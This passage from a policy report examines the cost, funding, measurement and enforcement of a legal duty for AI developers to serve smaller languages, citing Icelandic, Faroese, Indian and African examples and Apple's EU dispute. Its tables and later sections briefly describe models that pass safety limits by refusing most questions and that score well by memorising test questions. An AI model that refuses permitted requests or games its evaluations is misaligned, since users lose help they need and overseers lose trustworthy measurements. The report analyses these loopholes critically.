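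Iceland pursued a more ambitious goal. Its 2019–2022 language technology programme had a budget of about €20 million, or roughly €50 per inhabitant (Rögnvaldsson, 2022, *The Icelandic Language in the Digital Age*). The programme paid for speech recognition, speech synthesis, translation and grammar checking. Wages are also far higher in Iceland than in Kenya. A law that required every feature to work as well as in English might cost closer to the Icelandic figure than to the one in the example.

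### A language with 50,000 speakers

A smaller language needs almost the same work. In the example, only the recordings cost much less, because a small community cannot supply as many. Wanzare and colleagues needed 1,195 people to record 723 hours of Dholuo. In a language with 50,000 speakers, the same number of people would be one speaker in 42.

The Faroe Islands, with roughly 55,000 people, collected less data. *Ravnursson Faroese Speech and Transcripts* (Hernández Mena, Simonsen and Gudnason, 2024) describes 109 hours of speech from 433 speakers, the same number of hours used in the example. The Talutøkni Foundation's *Ravnur BLARK 1.0* adds a dictionary of 24,000 words and 25 million words of text. These resources are useful, but a model trained on 109 hours of speech may recognise speech less well than one trained on 750 hours.

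The net cost of serving the smaller language is about a fifth higher than for the larger one, although it has only a hundredth of the speakers. The developer saves on recordings and computing but loses nearly all of the revenue. The net cost per speaker is about 120 times as high, at about $250 for each new user compared with $2 in the larger language. It would be even higher in a rich country, since transcription alone costs $90 to $180 per hour of audio in the United States, according to Diarra and colleagues.

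Given these figures, a cost-benefit test based on what users pay would exclude most small languages. The service could still be worth providing, because a community may value its language far more than its members can pay for an AI subscription.

### Three ways to pay

Suppose a duty covers ten languages with five million speakers each. The table compares a developer that earns $10 billion a year with a start-up that earns $5 million and has few users in these languages. In the levy case, these are the only two companies, and the fund pays one of them to provide the service.

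| Who pays | Large developer | Start-up |
|---|---|---|
| Each provider absorbs its own cost | $5.2 million (0.05% of revenue) | $6.8 million (137%) |
| Levy fund | $5.2 million (0.05%) | $2,600 (0.05%) |
| General taxation | No direct charge | No direct charge |

If the large developer covers the cost, the money will come from its shareholders or its other customers. Passing the cost on to customers would add about one cent to a $20 monthly subscription. The start-up could not comply, so lawmakers would have to exempt it or phase in the duty as it grew.

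This route is a cross-subsidy, and cross-subsidies break down when the customers who overpay can leave. American telephone companies had that problem with city customers. Hardly anyone would switch to an exempt open-weight model to avoid a charge of 0.05% of revenue, but the risk grows with the number of languages. A thousand languages with 50,000 speakers each would cost the large developer 6.3% of its revenue, which might well lead some customers to switch.

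A levy fund would spread the cost across the customers of all the AI companies that pay into it. Small firms would pay little, and the directive lets countries exempt those with low turnover. The fund could buy the recordings, text and test in the example once, for $0.7 million per language, while ten developers working separately would spend a total of $6.8 million per language.

The European rules would also limit the build-up of unspent money seen in many African funds, because companies share only a net cost that the regulator has already calculated. But a national fund may have little revenue to levy. In the earlier example of a poor country that spends $20 million a year on AI, covering a single language would require a levy of 2.6%.

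Revenue can also shift to products that the levy does not cover. The American fund's rate has risen to 48.3% largely because customers moved from telephone calls to services it does not charge. AI companies could shift revenue more easily, for example by including a chatbot in the price of office software or a phone. Falling prices could also reduce AI revenue, while the people who mark answers would still need the same pay.

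A broader levy on every company selling AI could charge the same money twice. Say a developer sells model access for $100 to a company that uses it in a $150 medical chatbot. A levy on both sales would apply to $250, although the final customer paid only $150. An annex to the European Union directive tells countries to avoid this kind of double charge. They could let the chatbot company deduct the $100, as it would under a value added tax.

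If general taxation covers the cost, all taxpayers share it, including people who never use AI. Start-ups benefit most, because they pay no special charge and can use publicly funded data. Iceland, for example, released the results of its programme free of charge under open licences.

Tax funding does not depend on AI revenue, but governments can cut it. The Government of Iceland's *Language Technology Programme for Icelandic 2024-2026* (2024) proposed at least 200 million krónur a year, about €1.3 million, compared with an average of about €5 million under the earlier programme. The proposed budget included 40 million krónur for maintenance. Governments can easily neglect maintenance, as users of Slovenia's speech synthesiser found. The steering group behind the proposal also reported disagreement over whether Iceland should keep building its own tools when adapting foreign ones might be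 cheaper.

Using tax money to fund language data does not by itself oblige any developer to use it. One workable arrangement would be for governments to pay for recordings and tests, which all developers could share, and for large developers to pay for training and evaluating their own models. Governments would have to pay a larger share for languages with very few speakers.

### An equal-price rule

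Nearly all developers already charge the same price per token in every language, so to be effective, an equal-price rule would have to require the same price for the same content.

The rule would change what developers gain from a better tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Suppose an English request costs a developer $1 in computing and sells for $1.50, and the same request in another language needs 1.85 times as many tokens.

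| | Price | Cost | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | $1.50 | $1.00 | $0.50 |
| Other language, price per token | $2.78 | $1.85 | $0.93 |
| Other language, equal-price rule | $1.50 | $1.85 | −$0.35 |

When the developer charges per token, it earns almost twice as much from the less efficient language, provided customers who use that language stay. Under an equal-price rule, it loses money on that language unless it brings the token premium below 1.5.

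But the developer could avoid the loss by giving shorter answers, limiting the number of messages or dropping the language. An equal-price rule therefore needs a duty to serve alongside it.

Other customers would not have to pay much more. If 5% of requests were in the less efficient language, raising every price by about 3% would cover the cost of the extra computing.

Regulators would also need to define equal content. They could count the tokens in a fixed set of translated texts and require a discount for each language that offsets its extra tokens. Serval found that comparing prices per token across companies is misleading, because Anthropic's newest tokenizer divides the same English articles into 84,000 tokens, while others use 52,000 to 54,000. Developers would have to detect the language of each request, which is difficult when people mix languages, and some users might disguise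 English text to get the discount.

Tiered pricing can also widen the cost gap between languages in long conversations. Google charges $2 per million input tokens for Gemini 3.1 Pro for prompts of up to 200,000 tokens and $4 for longer ones. Serval simulated a conversation in which the user's software resends the whole history at every turn. The French version crossed the limit at turn 29 and the English one at turn 41. Between those turns, each French turn cost 2.8 times as much as the English one, although it used only 1.41 times as many tokens. A discount on the basic price would not fix this unless the limit also varied by language.

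Better tokenizers would remove much of the need for a rule, but probably not all of it. By Somide's figures, the yearly bill for an Amharic service is 96% lower with Gemma 4 than with GPT-5. Gemma 4 uses about a third as many tokens, and its prices are about a ninth of GPT-5's. Amharic still costs about two and a half times as much as English with Gemma 4.

Making a tokenizer more efficient for one language can also make other languages more expensive. Serval's French tokenizer needed 11.5% fewer tokens for French than Mistral's of the same size, but 30% more for Spanish and 38% more for German. Developers cannot easily lower a language's token count in a model they have already trained. When Serval added about 24,000 French tokens to Qwen3's vocabulary, the premium fell only from 1.56 to 1.43, and using the new tokens would require retraining part of the model.

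A service priced the same in dollars everywhere can still be unaffordable in some countries. The Nigerian naira went from about 900 to 1,360 per dollar between January 2024 and June 2026, so a service with an unchanged dollar price cost Nigerian customers about 51% more in their own currency.

### Whether falling prices make a duty cheap or unnecessary

Computing costs fall faster than the other costs. If the developer in the large-language example could serve its new users at Gemma 4's token counts and list prices, its computing cost would drop from $339,000 to about $42,000, and its net cost from $523,000 to $226,000. It would then break even if 3.5% of the new users paid. For the language with 50,000 speakers, the net cost would hardly change, because computing is a small part of it.

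Most of the remaining cost is labor, and automation may reduce some of it. Diarra and colleagues cite research that produced artificial voice recordings in Hausa, Dholuo and Chichewa for less than 1% of the cost of human ones. They also warn that models trained on such recordings can perform poorly on real speech. In the large-language example, even free recordings would save only $61,000 a year.

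People who think a duty is unnecessary can point to developers that serve small languages without one. GPT-5.4, for example, played Hakimov and colleagues' games as well in Maltese as in English. Companies and foundations also pay for work on much less established languages. Microsoft's *LINGUA Africa Open Call* lists 26 funded projects in more than 50 African languages, including Tjwao and Doma.

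But voluntary funding is small compared with the need. The Gates Foundation's *Masakhane Research Foundation* (2025) records a grant of about $5 million over 40 months for models and tools in African languages. At the example's rates, that would cover the fixed costs of about two languages. In Iceland, Microsoft gave about six million krónur to a project led by the University of Iceland. That was 3% of what the steering group wanted the state to spend each year.

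For languages with millions of speakers, a duty may turn out to be both cheap and unnecessary. If serving five million people becomes profitable, developers will probably do it anyway, and the net cost of requiring it will be close to zero. The duty would still protect speakers if a developer neglected the language or withdrew from it. For a language with 50,000 speakers, a duty would be neither cheap nor unnecessary unless general-purpose models learn the language without special data.

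A duty would cost money even if a model became good in a language without extra recordings, text or training, because the developer would still have to prove it. In both examples, building the test, marking the answers and testing for safety cost $407,000 a year.

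## How adequate AI service could be measured and enforced

Testing was the largest cost in both examples of a language duty. Lawmakers would have to decide what the tests measure, who runs them and what happens to a developer that fails.

### Six possible standards

A provider could meet any one of the standards below and still serve people badly.

| Standard | What it captures | How a provider could pass without serving people well | Data needed |
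|---|---|---|---|
| List of supported languages | Whether the product offers the language | Translate the menus and give poor answers | The product itself |
| Minimum score | Quality in that language | Train the model on the test questions | A reliable test in each language |
| Parity ratio | The gap with English | Do equally badly in both languages | The same test in both languages |
| Real tasks judged by speakers | Whether people can use the answers | Write fluent answers whose errors only an expert would notice | Local questions, paid speakers and experts |
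| Equal price | What the same content costs | Give shorter answers | Prices and token counts for matching texts |
| Equal safety | How often answers do harm | Refuse most questions | Local safety tests, with a separate count of refusals |

Combining standards would close some of these loopholes. A provider that refused most medical questions in Hausa would meet a limit on harmful answers, but speakers evaluating the service would report that it had not helped them. They would also notice if a provider shortened its answers to comply with an equal-price rule.

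Equal safety takes more than translating English safety tests. Outlook India's *AI Summit 2026* reports Microsoft researcher Kalika Bali's view that Western models are built around race and largely overlook caste, the main source of inequality in India. A model could pass a Hindi translation of an American test for racial stereotypes and still insult people because of their caste.

Harmful answers are also rare in a good model, so measuring how often they occur takes a large sample. To be 95% confident that fewer than one answer in 100 is harmful, evaluators must check about 300 answers and find no harmful ones. For a limit of one in 1,000, they must check about 3,000, the number used in the earlier cost example.

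### Which model and which test

Suppose a law requires a parity ratio of at least 95%. On Anthropic's November exam figures for Yoruba, Claude Fable 5.2 would pass with 98.5% and the cheaper Claude Haiku 5.5 would fail with 87.0%. A company that gave paying users its best model and free users the cheap one could comply by submitting only the best model's score, even though its free users got a model that fails the requirement.

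A law could require every model to pass, but a developer might then stop offering its cheap model in Yoruba. The law could instead average the models' ratios, weighted by use. If nine in ten Yoruba conversations used Haiku, the average would be about 88%, and the company would have to raise Fable's share from 10% to about 70% to reach 95%. The regulator would need to know how many people use each model in each language, and only the company has those figures.

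The choice of test can also decide which models pass. In the games that Hakimov and colleagues used, GPT-5.4 would fail a 95% rule in seven of the 23 official EU languages other than English, and Claude Opus 4.8 would fail in 11. Both would fail in Spanish, although even Haiku reached 98% of its English score in Spanish on Anthropic's exam. Some results are also too close to the threshold to be reliable. GPT-5.4 would pass in Swedish with 95.6% and fail in Slovenian with 93.8%, but it played only one set of games in each language, so chance could explain the difference. A regulator would need to repeat the test and allow a margin of error.

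A test's difficulty also affects whether it reveals gaps between languages. *XLGoBench* (Jain, Jyothi and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on about 140,000 logic puzzles in English and six other languages. In one puzzle, the model has to work out how much money a merchant has left after hundreds of transactions, listed in jumbled order. The models solved the easiest puzzles in every language, and their accuracy collapsed on the hardest ones. Gaps between languages appeared on puzzles of intermediate difficulty and were generally largest in Tamil and Telugu.

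For example, a model might solve 100% of easy puzzles in both English and Telugu, 80% of medium ones in English but 60% in Telugu, and 2% of hard ones in both. Its parity ratio would be 1.00 on the easy puzzles, 0.75 on the medium ones, and 1.00 on the hard ones. A regulator that used an easy test would miss the gap. As models improve, the regulator would have to keep making the test harder.

### How well current tests reflect real use

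Many tests in other languages are translated from English, which adds errors. Jain and colleagues cite mistakes in two popular tests, MMLU and MGSM. On MGSM, a set of school maths problems, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 1.2% lower in Telugu than in English. Nobody can tell whether a gap that small comes from the model or the translation.

Locally written tests avoid translation errors and can cover what people there need to know. But once anyone publishes a test, its questions can end up in a model's training data. A model that can answer 70% of new questions will score 85% if it has memorised half of the test. Jain and colleagues avoid this by generating new puzzles each time. Medical questions are harder to generate, so a regulator would probably keep its current questions secret and publish them after each round so that developers could challenge mistakes.

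Most languages have only one benchmark or none, so researchers often have no second test to check a result against.

The AI Language Proficiency Monitor (Pomerenke, Nothnagel and Ostermann, 2025) is a public website that ranks AI models in up to 200 languages and updates daily. It combines existing tests of translation, general knowledge, maths and other skills. If a test is not available in one of the 100 most spoken languages, the site uses a version translated by Google's software. It puts the results on a common scale and averages them into a single score for each model and language.

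The monitor is useful for showing donors and governments where models are weak, but in 2025 it was too imprecise to use for enforcing a law. It tested each model on only ten questions per task and language, so a model that is right 80% of the time would get all ten right about one time in nine. Four potential users told Pomerenke and colleagues that they liked the site's simplicity but doubted that academic tests predict how well an application works in a language.

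**Automatic scoring.** Software can score translations cheaply by comparing them with a human reference, but its scores may not match the judgments of people who speak the language. Adjovi, Eiselen and Mitra (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation*, tested translations from English into Hausa and Fongbe, a West African language with 2.3 million speakers. Speakers gave the Hausa translations 4.0 to 4.5 out of 5 and the Fongbe ones 1.0 to 2.2. In Hausa, speakers preferred GPT-4o Mini, but Claude Sonnet 4 scored highest on every automatic measure.

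That disagreement is weak evidence, because only three people per language rated 50 sentences from three models. There is stronger evidence in other results. One automatic measure, COMET, gave its highest Fongbe score to Qwen2.5-7B, whose translations did so poorly on other measures that the researchers left them out of the human ratings. Some reference texts were also wrong, including a "Fongbe" sentence that was in Chinese. Adjovi and colleagues found that the models' ranking became stable only with samples of at least 2,500 sentences.

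### Samiksha's questions from Indian users

Samiksha is a set of tests that starts from the questions Indian users want to ask. Bhatia and colleagues say community health workers helped shape it, but *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) describes somewhat different contributors to Samiksha's health test.

1. The researchers interviewed five Indian health organisations, four of which already ran chatbots, about what people ask and what makes an answer useful.
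2. Karya, an organisation that offers paid digital work, recruited 15 native speakers of Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. They wrote 810 questions that they would put to a doctor, nurse or pharmacist. One asked whether eating papaya leaves helps against dengue fever.
3. Three AI models answered the questions.
4. A group of 23 native speakers rated the answers for clarity, helpfulness, apparent accuracy and completeness. They also compared the answers in pairs and recorded their reasons.

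Writing local questions can be inexpensive, at least in India. The writers earned 10 rupees per question, or less than $100 for all 810, not counting the researchers' time.

The researchers also had two AI models, GPT-4o and Sarvam-M, rate the answers. They gave nearly every answer close to full marks. Their scores had a correlation of only about 0.13 with the human ratings, compared with 0.40 with each other, though their scores and the human ratings both put the same model last. Newer models may rate answers better, but a regulator would have to check that in each language before relying on them.

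Samiksha's raters judged accuracy from general knowledge, so they could have missed a fluent answer that gave the wrong dose of a medicine. A regulator would need doctors to check the accuracy of medical answers. The 15 people who wrote the questions were aged 19 to 36, all but one had been to university, and all used chatbots regularly. Older people and those who cannot read may ask different questions.

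People can evaluate AI models on a large scale. *PARIKSHA* collected 90,000 human judgements of 29 models in ten Indian languages. Karya reports in *Evaluating Multilingual LLMs at Scale* that it completed one large evaluation for Microsoft Research within three weeks. Finding enough raters would be much harder in a language with 50,000 speakers.

### Who must comply and who runs the tests

A developer trains the model, while a deployer, such as a hospital or a software company, builds a service on it. Only the developer can easily improve a commercial model's Yoruba, but the deployer chooses the model, writes its instructions and decides whether a nurse checks the answers. It would make sense for large developers to test each model by language, and for deployers to test the finished service for risky uses. The developer of an open-weight model could publish its test results when it releases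 the model.

A size threshold should count a company's users in the whole country. If it counted only people who use the service in Igbo, a company whose AI worked very poorly in Igbo would have few such users and would escape the duty because its service was bad.

Letting companies certify themselves would be cheap, but the results would be hard to trust. An outside laboratory also has a reason to be lenient if the developer chooses and pays it. Bank examinations show how easily a test can end up passing nearly everyone. A regulator could assign the laboratory and recover the cost through a fee. The testers should use ordinary accounts, including free ones, so that a company cannot give them a better version than the public gets. They would also need to repeat the tests when the company changes the model.

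Few countries are ready to measure and enforce adequate AI service. Adams and colleagues report that only 28 of 135 countries have an independent body to oversee AI. The Collective Intelligence Project's *The Road to the India AI Impact Summit* warns that countries may start using AI widely before they can test it. Neighbouring countries could share a testing laboratory, especially if they have languages in common.

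### Sanctions against a foreign company

A fine works only if it costs more than complying. Suppose a developer earns $5 million a year in a small country, and serving a neglected language there would cost it a net $523,000 a year, as in the earlier example. A fine of 10% of local revenue would be $500,000, so the developer would save money by paying it every year instead of complying. If the developer earns $10 billion worldwide, a fine of 10% of worldwide revenue would be $1 billion, but a small country could struggle to collect it from a company with no office or assets there.

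The country has more power over the company's local customers. It could forbid hospitals and banks to use a model for advice in Hausa until the model passes the test. The developer would then lose sales without anyone having to collect a fine. This works best when a competing model has passed. Otherwise hospitals lose a tool and patients gain only protection from bad answers. Blocking the whole product would be worse, because people who use it in well-served languages would lose it too.

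Several countries could adopt the same test and sanction, so that a developer could avoid them only by leaving all of those countries. In a foreword to the index by Adams and colleagues, Robert Opp of the UN Development Programme recommends coalitions of countries that mostly use AI made elsewhere. A coalition might also withstand the kind of tariff threat South Africa faced.

### When a company withholds the product

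Apple's dispute with the European Union shows how a large company can respond to a rule it dislikes, though this rule is about competition, not language. The EU's Digital Markets Act requires the largest technology platforms to give rivals access on equal terms, so Apple would have to let other companies' assistants use the iPhone functions that Siri AI uses.

In June 2026 Apple announced that it would not release Siri AI on iPhones and iPads in the EU, and gave no date for a later release. *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (Chan, 2026) reports both sides' explanations. Apple said that the Commission's reading of the law would give other assistants direct access to users' data without essential protections, and that the Commission had rejected a solution Apple proposed to introduce over 18 months. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, replied that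 Apple had merely asked for an 18-month exemption and that the decision not to release the product was "Apple's and Apple's only".

Both accounts can be largely true. The law does not ban Siri AI, but it prevents Apple from releasing it on the terms Apple prefers, and Apple then chose to wait. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether it did so to protect users' data or to pressure the Commission. Bloomberg's Mark Gurman suspects pressure, according to van Genabith's *Siri AI noch mindestens fünf Monate nicht in Europa* (2026). In October, Gurman thought a delay of about five months would be the best case. The two sides have kept talking, and iClarified's *Apple CEO Tim Cook Holds 'Constructive' Talks With EU* (2026) reports a meeting with the EU's technology chief.

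Apple delayed the product despite the size of the European market. Europe provides nearly 27% of Apple's sales, and companies that break the act risk fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue, according to PhoneArena's *The Siri AI debacle on your iPhone is Apple's fault*. Apple avoids the risk of a fine by not releasing the product, so a higher fine can make withholding a product more attractive.

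Apple also delayed Siri AI without leaving the EU. It kept selling iPhones there and planned to offer Siri AI on Macs and its Vision Pro headset, according to Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU*. An AI developer could similarly stay in a country and switch off only its voice assistant or its free version. Language features can be delayed too. Apple's *The Digital Markets Act’s impacts on EU users* (2025) blamed the same law for delaying live translation through AirPods, its earphones.

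Apple added Slovenian to its software, for a country of about two million people, at relatively little cost and without giving competitors access to the iPhone. A language duty would not help competitors either, so developers would have less reason to resist it than Apple had to resist the Digital Markets Act. Cost could still drive developers out of a country. Suppose a developer makes $4 million a year in profit in a country, and each required language has 50,000 speakers and a net cost of $632,000. The developer would still make a small profit with six required languages, but with seven it would lose money and probably leave.

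Lawmakers cannot force a foreign company to stay, but they could make leaving less likely by adding languages to the requirement gradually and paying part of the cost for the smallest ones. They could also require several months' notice before a company withdraws a language, so that clinics and schools have time to find a replacement.

### Lighter options

A law could require developers to publish each model's scores by language, including the cheapest model's, and to list the languages they have not tested. The regulator would have to choose the tests, because developers would pick flattering ones. A clinic could then compare models before buying, and journalists could embarrass a company that neglected millions of speakers. Because a company could comply by publishing a bad score, the law would give it little reason to leave the market, but would also do little for a language that every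 developer serves badly.

A ministry can write a test into a contract for an AI product and pay only if the product passes. This requires no power over foreign companies. But Opp points out that governments often adopt AI through many small decisions about suppliers and office software, outside formal AI rules. A condition in large contracts would miss a chatbot added in a software update. Fewer than one in five countries require public bodies to disclose the algorithms they use, so citizens often can't tell which services should have passed the test. A public register would help, as would applying the condition to renewals and free trials.

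**A duty limited to essential services.** Lawmakers could set minimum standards only for health, emergency and government services, where a wrong answer can do the most harm. Testing would also be cheaper. Marking 300 answers in each of the three areas would cost about $16,000 for each version of a model, compared with $54,000 for the 3,000 answers in the earlier example. With 300 answers, regulators could rule out a harm rate above one in 100 in each area, but not one above one in 1,000. They might therefore want to test more answers on health than on renewing a driving licence.

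People also take medical questions to general chatbots, so a duty that covered only products sold for health care would not protect a tuberculosis patient who asks ChatGPT in Hausa whether to stop treatment. Lawmakers could require specialised services to pass the full test and large general chatbots to keep harmful health answers below a set limit. They would also need to limit unnecessary refusals, because otherwise a chatbot could comply by telling every patient to see a doctor, even those who live a day's journey from one.
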